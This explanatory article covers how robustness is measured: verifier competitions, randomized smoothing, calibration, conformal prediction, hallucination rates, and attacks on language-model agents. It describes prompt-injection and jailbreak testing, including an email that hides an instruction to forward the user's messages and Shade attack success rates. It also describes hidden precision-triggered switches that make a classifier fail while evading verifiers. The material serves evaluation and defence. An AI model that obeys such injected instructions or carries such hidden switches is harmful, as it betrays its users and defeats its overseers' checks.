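Writing a competitive verifier has become much easier. A two-person team at Stony Brook University used the AI coding agent Claude Code to write the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems and gave no wrong answers.

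The competition counts a claimed proof as correct unless somebody produces a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. It may have found better bounds, but it also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The transformer problems are a poor check on such claims because their creators had removed cases with known adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that others can check.

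### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Ladner and colleagues also report certified accuracy for six image classifiers that Kaulen trained with current methods. Certified training includes interval bounds in the loss, so the network learns weights that keep those bounds tight. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Apart from the images it certified and those on which it timed out, every image was either misclassified to begin with or has an adversarial example. The certified accuracy plus the share of timeouts is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robustness, shown in the last column.

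| Test (L-infinity budget) | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
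| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is about six points lower than the other network's, but it may be the more robust of the two, because the verifier timed out on more than twice as many of its images. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks used about 35 days of machine time without determining whether the networks were robust on those images.

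At 8/255, however, the verifier settled nearly every image, so the standard network's true robustness on this test set lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. At the same budget, the leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. Most of the gap between 35% and 74% therefore comes from the certified network's fragility, not from weak proofs. The network is fragile on more than 60% of the images because training for tight bounds lowered its accuracy so much.

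The leading network has no proof of robustness, so its true robustness could in principle be far below 73.71%. But better attacks have so far lowered the scores of well-tested adversarially trained networks by only a few points, so the leading network is probably still much more robust than the certified one. The certified network is the better choice only if a guarantee for about a third of images is worth more than much higher accuracy across all images, which seems unlikely for most image classifiers.

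### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers examine a network's internal calculations, so they depend heavily on its size and design. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's answers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, labels each copy using f, and returns the most common label.

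If f gives the winning label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change with an L2 norm below R can alter the answer of g, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

As before, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Suppose σ is 0.5, "dog" gets 99% of the votes and "cat" gets the other 1%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16.

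The proof asks which classifier f, among all those that give "dog" 99% of the vote at the original image, would lose the most votes when the attacker moves the image by δ. The answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its vote for "dog" falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

For a change of length 1, the share of votes for "dog" is Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, so "dog" still wins. At length 1.16, the vote is tied. Any real classifier loses no more votes than this one.

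With two classes, the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the original network's nearest error. Here the radius is guaranteed, but only for the vote. The network f may still have an adversarial example very close to the original image, so the system in use must take the vote on every input.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies and allows a 0.1% chance of error. If 9,900 of the 10,000 votes are for "dog", the lower limit on p_A is about 98.65%, and the certified radius falls from 1.16 to about 1.11. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of just 1.60, because 10,000 votes cannot rule out that a small share of all possible noisy copies would get a different label. With 100,000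 unanimous votes, the radius would be 1.91. These certificates are therefore statistical, and on average up to one in 1,000 could be wrong.

Heavier noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues chose the best σ for each radius on ImageNet:

| L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
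| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

No other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet pictures at the time, but the certified radii are small. A change with an L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, moves each value by about a third of a brightness step. RobustBench's ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows a change with an L2 norm about twelve times as large.

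More recent systems remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying each copy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* does this on ImageNet with a denoiser of 552 million weights and a classifier of 305 million. It also varies σ between pictures, because no single noise level works well at both small and large radii. A denoiser can estimate the noise incorrectly, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that this lowers accuracy at large radii. Training the classifier to tolerate these errors raised certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

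*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains on CIFAR-10 for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Its method has a certified accuracy of 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. The method calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network near each image, which also makes it nearly ten times faster. The figures are strictly certified only if the calculation also bounds the approximation's error.

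### CLEVER, an estimate without a proof

CLEVER (Weng et al., 2018) estimates the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example by dividing the network's margin by the steepest slope near the image. In the two-pixel network, the slopes of s are (0, 2) where x₁ is larger and (1, 1) where x₂ is larger. Each pair adds up to 2, so changing each pixel by at most ε can lower s by at most 2ε. Since s starts at 0.5, the safe radius is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, which matches the true distance exactly.

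A real network has too many regions to check, so CLEVER calculates the slopes at random points near the image. It then estimates the steepest slope from the largest ones in the sample, using extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs. If the sample misses a small, steep region, the estimated radius will be too large.

Goodfellow objected in the same year that CLEVER estimates a bound without proving it, and that gradient masking can inflate the estimate just as it can make attacks fail. If a defence rounds every pixel, for example, nearly all the sampled slopes are zero, so the estimated safe radius is enormous. Weng and colleagues replied that an evaluator can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes, as attackers do. This deals with masking the evaluator knows about, but the score still comes from a sample, so it is not a proven bound. CLEVER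 may be useful for comparing networks, but it should not count towards certified accuracy.

### Small neighbourhoods and artificial changes

A valid certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one image. A second photograph of a stop sign, taken one step further back, differs from the first by far more than 8/255 in many pixels, so it needs its own proof. Certified accuracy on a test set therefore does not certify any new image. A system could try to certify each new image as it arrives, but a verifier that takes up to 1,000 seconds is too slow for a moving car, and so is processing 10,000 noisy copies of every frame.

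When a network has few input variables, a proof can cover every situation instead of a sample. One group of VNN-COMP problems concerns controllers with two to six inputs, and the property must hold over the whole range of possible states. The winner settled all 12 problems, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

The property being certified may also be the wrong one. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a University of Pennsylvania workshop, calls norm-bounded changes a narrow and artificial threat model, since practical changes come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. It adds that formal verification often cannot handle robustness to such changes because nobody can write it down as a formula.

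Some VNN-COMP problems do use more realistic changes, such as camera movements in indoor scenes and rewordings of sentences. The winner solved 99 of the 100 camera problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. For the sentence filters, each problem covers the smallest box that contains a sentence and its rewordings, each represented as a list of 30 numbers. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a point inside a box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

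### Certified steering between tested conditions

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, found a way to describe fog, night and low sun to a verifier. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car at 20 miles an hour on a highway and on an arterial road with tighter corners. On each road, one network trained only in clear conditions and the other in all four. At many camera positions along the route, the simulator rendered the same view in clear air and, for example, in fog. Every blend of the two images has the form

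x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier then has one unknown number at each position instead of thousands of independent pixels. Ghalan and colleagues split the range of s into 16 pieces, applied CROWN to each and kept the worst result, which is a limit on how far fog of any strength in this family can move the steering.

To connect steering with safety, they averaged the deviation over the whole lap. They then calculated that a constant steering error of 1.2% of the steering range, or about 0.8 degrees, would use up the car's 0.67 metres of spare room on either side in 1.85 seconds. A network passes if its average deviation cannot exceed this limit, even if the fog's strength differs at every camera position.

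On the highway, the verdicts matched simulated driving in all six tests with fog, night or low sun. This is weak confirmation, because Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85-second value based on when cars left the lane on that same highway. On the arterial road, where they kept the same value, four of six verdicts matched. In the other two, the verifier did not certify a network that stayed in its lane in fog and at night. It had found patterns of changing fog or darkness that would push the average 18% and 21% over the limit, but the test drives kept the fog or darkness at one strength for the whole lap.

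Ghalan and colleagues also report failures "between the test cases". For the clear-trained network on the arterial road, full-strength fog produced 69% of the permitted deviation, while fog at 41% strength produced 101%. With low sun, the figures were 37% at full strength and 187% at 60% strength. They attribute the car leaving its lane on every lap to these failures, but those laps took place at full strength, where the calculated deviation was well within the limit. The laps therefore revealed a failure that could not be detected with the criterion, and nobody drove at the intermediate strengths to check whether they were worse. Averaging over the lap may be part of the problem, since a large error to the left can cancel one to the right.

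The blends are also only an approximation of thinner fog. Suppose full fog lets through 50% of the light from a nearby lane marking and 5% from a distant one. In a standard model of fog, halving the density raises these shares to 71% and 22%, but the halfway blend gives 75% and 53%, so the distant road looks much too clear. The steering bound is proven for the blended images, but applying it to thinner fog, or inferring from the average steering error that the car will stay in its lane, relies on assumptions that need testing on the road.

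### The verified model and the deployed one

Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

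Szász and colleagues used such sums to add a hidden switch to an MNIST classifier. The switch is an extra neuron that detects the precision of the computer's arithmetic and makes the network give wrong answers at a chosen precision. One version has 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another version responds to the order of addition, which can depend on how many images the computer processes at once. On one graphics card setup, its accuracy was 0.11% with one image at a time and 98.11% with ten.

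They ran ten verifier configurations, including versions of CROWN with branch and bound, on these networks. All ten missed both the precision switch and the best hidden of three switches based on the order of addition. The latter never activated in the eight computing environments they tried, but a verifier that is sound for every possible environment would still have to detect it. Careful handling of rounding inside the verifier does not solve this, because it protects a proof about the exact formula rather than about the program that runs.

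These failures require somebody to plant a switch, so they matter most when a buyer verifies a network from a supplier it does not trust. In a network nobody has tampered with, rounding errors are usually tiny and mainly threaten proofs with a very small margin. They do not threaten the proof for the two-pixel network at ε = 0.2, where the margin is 0.1. But small errors can add up over many layers, and Manino and colleagues cite work in which the errors were large enough to invalidate many existing proofs.

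Szász and colleagues suggest verifying the network for one known environment, with the precision and the order of every operation fixed. Bound propagation is then sound if it follows the same order and rounding rules. Another option is to verify the program code itself. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, none with more than 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11%, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

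## Whether a model's confidence warns of its errors

A classifier that misreads a stop sign in fog may still be usable if it signals that its answer is doubtful, so that the car can slow down or hand control to the driver. Safety arguments often depend on such a fallback. The usual signal is the classifier's confidence, which is its largest class probability. The fallback works only if confidence drops when errors become more likely, including in fog.

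### Expected calibration error

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pictures. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

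ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy(b) − confidence(b) |

Here n_b is the number of pictures in bin b, and n is the total. This invented example has 1,000 pictures.

| Confidence range | Pictures | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 2 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 3 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 98% | 94% | 4 | 2 |

The ECE is 7 points, or 0.07. The classifier is overconfident in every bin.

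ECE depends on the choice of bins. If a classifier is 80% confident and 90% accurate on half of the pictures, and 90% confident and 80% accurate on the rest, two bins give an ECE of 10 points but a single bin gives zero. Small test sets also distort ECE. With 15 bins of 100 pictures and an accuracy of about 80%, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 3 points by chance.

Even when a classifier's ECE is truly zero, its confidence may not help find its errors. Suppose that 70% of pictures show frogs and the rest show trucks, and a classifier answers "frog" with 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that anyone can get a perfect ECE this way.

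The Brier score does not have this loophole. For one picture and K classes, it is

(1/K) · Σ_k (p_k − t_k)²

where p_k is the probability the classifier gives to class k, and t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The always-frog classifier scores 0.09 on each frog and 0.49 on each truck, so its average is 0.21. A second classifier that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is about 0.05. Lower is better, and the best strategy is to give the true probabilities. However, the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a good score does not by itself show that the confidence is a reliable warning.

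### Handing over doubtful cases

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and hands over the rest. Coverage is the share of pictures it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The classifier in the first table gives these results:

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Errors among answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 220 of 1,000 | 22% |
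| 70% | 80% | 120 of 800 | 15% |
| 90% | 50% | 30 of 500 | 6% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Lowering the risk leaves more pictures for a person or backup system to handle. At the 90% threshold there are 500, of which the classifier had labelled 310 correctly.

The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the pictures, so halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but leave the curve unchanged. The always-frog classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't rank the pictures at all, so no threshold gets its risk below 30%.

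### Unfamiliar inputs

Sometimes none of the available labels is right, for example when a classifier of animals and vehicles receives a photograph of a house number. A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives each picture a novelty score, which may simply measure how low the classifier's confidence is. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots its detection rate against its false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. If three familiar pictures score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.6, the unfamiliar picture scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

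AUROC doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, only about 2% of the inputs it flags are unfamiliar.

Confidence can be a poor measure of how much an input differs from the training data. Ovadia and colleagues tested handwritten-digit classifiers on pictures that were not digits, and most of the methods still produced confident answers.

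### Confidence under corruption

The same 2019 study tested image classifiers on 16 types of corruption at five severities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity increased. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides a network's raw class scores by a constant chosen on held-out images before turning them into probabilities. It worked well on clean images, but even with it, ECE rose sharply under heavy corruption. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, did best overall, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit.

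*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older network designs with three newer ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on clean ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt, for example, was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error, or ECE (0.094 against 0.038). On ImageNet-C, the older networks' ECE rose as the corruption became more severe, while the newer networks' ECE fell.

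Part of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling out, which makes it less reassuring. If a network is 80% confident and 90% accurate in clear weather, and fog reduces both figures to 65%, its confidence has fallen by less than its accuracy, which offsets its initial underconfidence. Its ECE can therefore fall from 10 points to zero while it makes three and a half times as many errors.

Correcting the underconfidence on clean pictures can remove this protection. That probably explains why temperature scaling, which cut ConvNeXt's clean ECE to 0.016, raised the ECE of EVA, another newer network, by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. The favourable pattern also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on photographs of skin lesions, where ECE rose with the error rate for every network, old or new.

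Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied more realistic changes, such as a new mammography scanner or a different staining method for tissue samples. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and using ensembles improved the calibration of both. Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the pictures used for the correction, about one for every ten ordinary ones, also improved single networks' calibration under the new conditions. But it often worsened their calibration on familiar pictures, and in ensembles it tended to worsen calibration under the new conditions too.

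A buyer cannot safely choose a network by its calibration on clean data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked 16 networks for satellite images before and after corruption, and the clean ranking was a poor guide to the ranking under corruption. Clouds and sensor noise reduced both calibration and accuracy, so the networks' confidence was least reliable when they made the most errors.

Some newer corrections work better on corrupted pictures. *TrustMix* (2026) tunes its correction only on clean pictures, and had the lowest or joint lowest ECE at severity 5 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It improved the average loss less consistently. Like the Brier score, that loss penalizes uninformative probabilities, so the lower ECE does not establish that the corrected confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

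### Confidence under attack

Ovadia, Hekler, Roschewitz and their colleagues did not test crafted attacks, but there is good reason to distrust a model's confidence under gradient attacks. An attack that raises the loss can continue after the label changes and make the model more confident in its wrong answer.

For example, suppose the linear frog classifier's confidence grows with the distance of its score from zero. The original picture scores 200ε. An attacker needs 6.5% of the budget to bring the score to zero and 13% to bring it to −200ε, where the classifier is as confident in "truck" as it was in "frog". The full budget brings the score to −2,872ε, more than 14 times as far from zero as the original. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore reject the original picture before the attacked one. Temperature scaling would not help, because the attacked picture would still have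 the higher confidence.

An attacker can also push the confidence of correct answers below the threshold, so that the system hands over every picture. If a separate detector scores novelty, an adaptive attack can lower that score while changing the label. A fair test of rejection should therefore let the attacker target both the classifier and the detector, and count every wrong answer that gets past the threshold.

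### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single label and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The common version works like this:

1. Take n labelled calibration pictures that played no part in training. Score each as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
2. Choose a permitted error rate α, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
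3. For a new picture, include every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With nine calibration pictures and α = 20%, the cut-off is the eighth-lowest score. If that score is 0.60, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 40%. A picture with probabilities of 50% for "dog", 45% for "cat" and 5% for "frog" gets the set {dog, cat}. A cautious system could hand over any picture whose set has more than one label.

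The guarantee is

P( correct label is in the set ) ≥ 1 − α

and the reason is simple. If the new picture comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, which puts the correct label in the set. This holds for any classifier, however bad, although a bad one will need larger sets.

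The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that the new picture could swap places with any calibration picture without changing the probabilities. Fog breaks this assumption because it tends to raise the scores of new pictures above those of clear calibration pictures. An attacker breaks it by choosing a change that pushes the correct label's score above the cut-off. Even with exchangeability, the proof guarantees coverage only on average. If two pictures in ten are foggy, the sets could omit the correct label for every foggy picture and still achieve 80% coverage.

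*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that, on CIFAR-10-C with α at 20%, sets calibrated on clean pictures fell further short of the target coverage as noise increased. Calibrating on unlabelled noisy pictures, with the classifier's own predictions as labels, reduced the shortfall but tended to be too cautious. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also uses unlabelled pictures from the new conditions to correct the calibration. Such methods could help a car during a week of fog, but the car would first need to collect pictures in the fog, and an attacker can change tactics while pictures are being collected.

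### Language models that guess

A language model can hand over a question by saying that it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a company that benchmarks AI models, measures how often models do this on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

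The denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not to half of all questions.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at max effort. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, which is Argon's top setting according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Effort can change the rate a lot, since Carbon's is only 4% at medium.

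A model can have a higher rate and still give fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This table gives approximate values calculated from the published figures. The last column is the risk in selective prediction, leaving out partly correct answers.

| Model | Effort | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered |
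|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | max | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. Argon gives very few wrong answers, but it answers only about half of the questions.

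The rates can change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort. On the current questions, which exclude some that had become too easy, the rate is 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing partly to tests that give a point for a correct answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one. On such a test, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. If the test deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

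The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. With a one-point penalty, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Argon 46. In a question about a drug dose, a wrong answer might do five times as much harm as a correct one does good. With a five-point penalty, Argon would lead by about 38 to 19.

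## Language models and agents under attack and under ordinary faults

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by clicking buttons, sending email or editing files. Its errors can do damage directly, and either an attacker or an ordinary fault can cause them. Suppose a pop-up window appears while an agent is filling in a form. The window is an ordinary fault if it offers a software update, but an attack if someone wrote its text to make the agent send them the form, even though the two windows may look almost the same.

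Attacks on language models mainly take two forms. In a jailbreak, the user alters a harmful request so that the model complies. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent reads while working for somebody else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the user's recent messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people and compromise every agent that follows the instruction.

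A model can resist prompt injection better than it resists malicious requests from users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed its predecessor on every prompt injection test. But when run as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious user requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

Ordinary changes include typing errors, rephrased requests, pop-ups and tools that stop responding. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a robust agent that still finds the right departure time when an airline database starts returning its fields in a different order.

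### Measuring change without a norm

Pixel values lie on a scale, so a tester can limit how far each one moves, but words have no such scale. Changing one letter turns "do not delete the backup" into "do now delete the backup", which reverses the instruction. "Please leave the backup where it is" shares few letters with the original but means much the same. A limit on the number of changed letters would therefore allow the reversed instruction while ruling out the harmless paraphrase.

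When testers make ordinary changes to a prompt, such as rewording it, they check that the meaning stays the same. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a language model reworded 285 questions about whether to protect a living being or an object first. Two other models checked that each rewording kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. An objection from either model excluded the rewording, which left 262 questions. Rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in the choices of the four models tested.

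This filter makes the comparison fair, but it probably also removes some of the awkward phrasing that real users produce. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that users reorder their requirements, add irrelevant details and correct themselves halfway through a task. A model that handles tidy rewordings may still fail when users do these things.

Attacks on language models can usually change the input by any amount, because a jailbreak does not need to resemble the original request. The threat model instead limits the attacker's knowledge, tools and number of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) propose that the threat model also specify what counts as success and how likely each kind of harmful request is.

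### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. A lower rate means a more robust system, but only against the attacks in the test.

The rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

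1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 87% for 200. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary faults. An agent with an independent 1% chance of a fatal error at each step has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task.

Real attempts are seldom independent. The news site VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts had been independent, ten would have reached 86%. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack, while nearly every attempt failed in others. The formula, which assumes independence, is therefore a poor way to extrapolate from an average single-attempt rate.

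Two systems with the same single-attempt rate can also differ greatly under repeated attack. Suppose one system always complies with half of a set of harmful requests and never with the rest, while another complies with every request half the time. Both have a single-attempt rate of 50%. After ten attempts at each request, the first system's rate is still 50%, but the second's is 99.9%. Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar when they raised a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The average single-attempt rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success rates of individual requests became much more spread out.

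They say that ignoring the number of attempts is like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one in a medical trial. A larger sample would not make that comparison fair.

Counting successful attacks can rank two models differently from counting breached scenarios, even on the same set of attempts. In Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, an attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Fable 5.1 failed in two of the 2,800 attempts and Claude Opus 5 in five, so Fable 5.1 looks more robust by successful attacks. But Fable 5.1's failures were in two different scenarios, while all of Opus 5's were in one, so Opus 5 looks more robust by breached scenarios. The differences are too small to show that either model is better.

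### Stronger attackers

Like robust accuracy for image classifiers, attack success rates make a system look safe if the attack is poor. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on a fixed set of 1,804 prompt injections from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to attack AI models. Gray Swan had chosen attacks that worked on several models in its contests, but nobody had designed them for Fable 5.1. The model followed 0.1% of the injections at a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. The best model from another developer followed 9.2% within 15 attempts.

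Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then used it to attack the newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan later built a stronger version with longer training and more varied attacks. The table shows how often each version succeeded against models that reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards.

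| Model | Original Shade, attempts | Original Shade, scenarios | Stronger Shade, attempts | Stronger Shade, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 had looked more robust than Fable 5.1, but the stronger Shade attacker reversed that order, succeeding far more often against Opus 5.

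However, the Fable 5.1 figures mostly describe another model, because requests that a filter flags as a cybersecurity risk go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger Shade came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. That is encouraging, but those requests may have been easier to resist because the filter had removed the most suspicious ones. The figure for the whole system matters more to a user, since an attacker needs only one weak part.

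Safeguard probes that inspect tool outputs for hidden instructions reduced the stronger Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 to 12.80% of attempts, though it still breached 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically powerful, because it trained on the test scenarios and because repeated attempts at a real target risk detection. That is a fair objection to reading 57% as a forecast, but it is less reassuring for prompt injection by email, where an attacker can spread attempts over thousands of people.

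### The judge's errors

Suppose a judge misses 10% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes. If attacks truly succeed against one model 2% of the time and against another 10% of the time, the measured rates are

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

The second model is five times as easy to attack but appears only twice as easy. Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 attempts.

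Judges may also apply different standards. One may count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, while another requires instructions that would work. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that many had adopted their criteria from earlier datasets or judges without stating them. It then applied eight judges to identical answers. The choice of judge and cut-off changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. Success rates from papers with different judges are therefore not safe to compare, although the experiment used only two models and two attacks and does not show how often rankings change.

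### Rewording a question

Scoring also affects measurements of ordinary robustness. Researchers had widely reported that small changes in wording cause large changes in a language model's accuracy. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flaw or Artifact?* with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates, and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring. For example, if the expected answer is "New York City" and a new template leads the model to write "NYC", an exact-match scorer marks the correct answer wrong.

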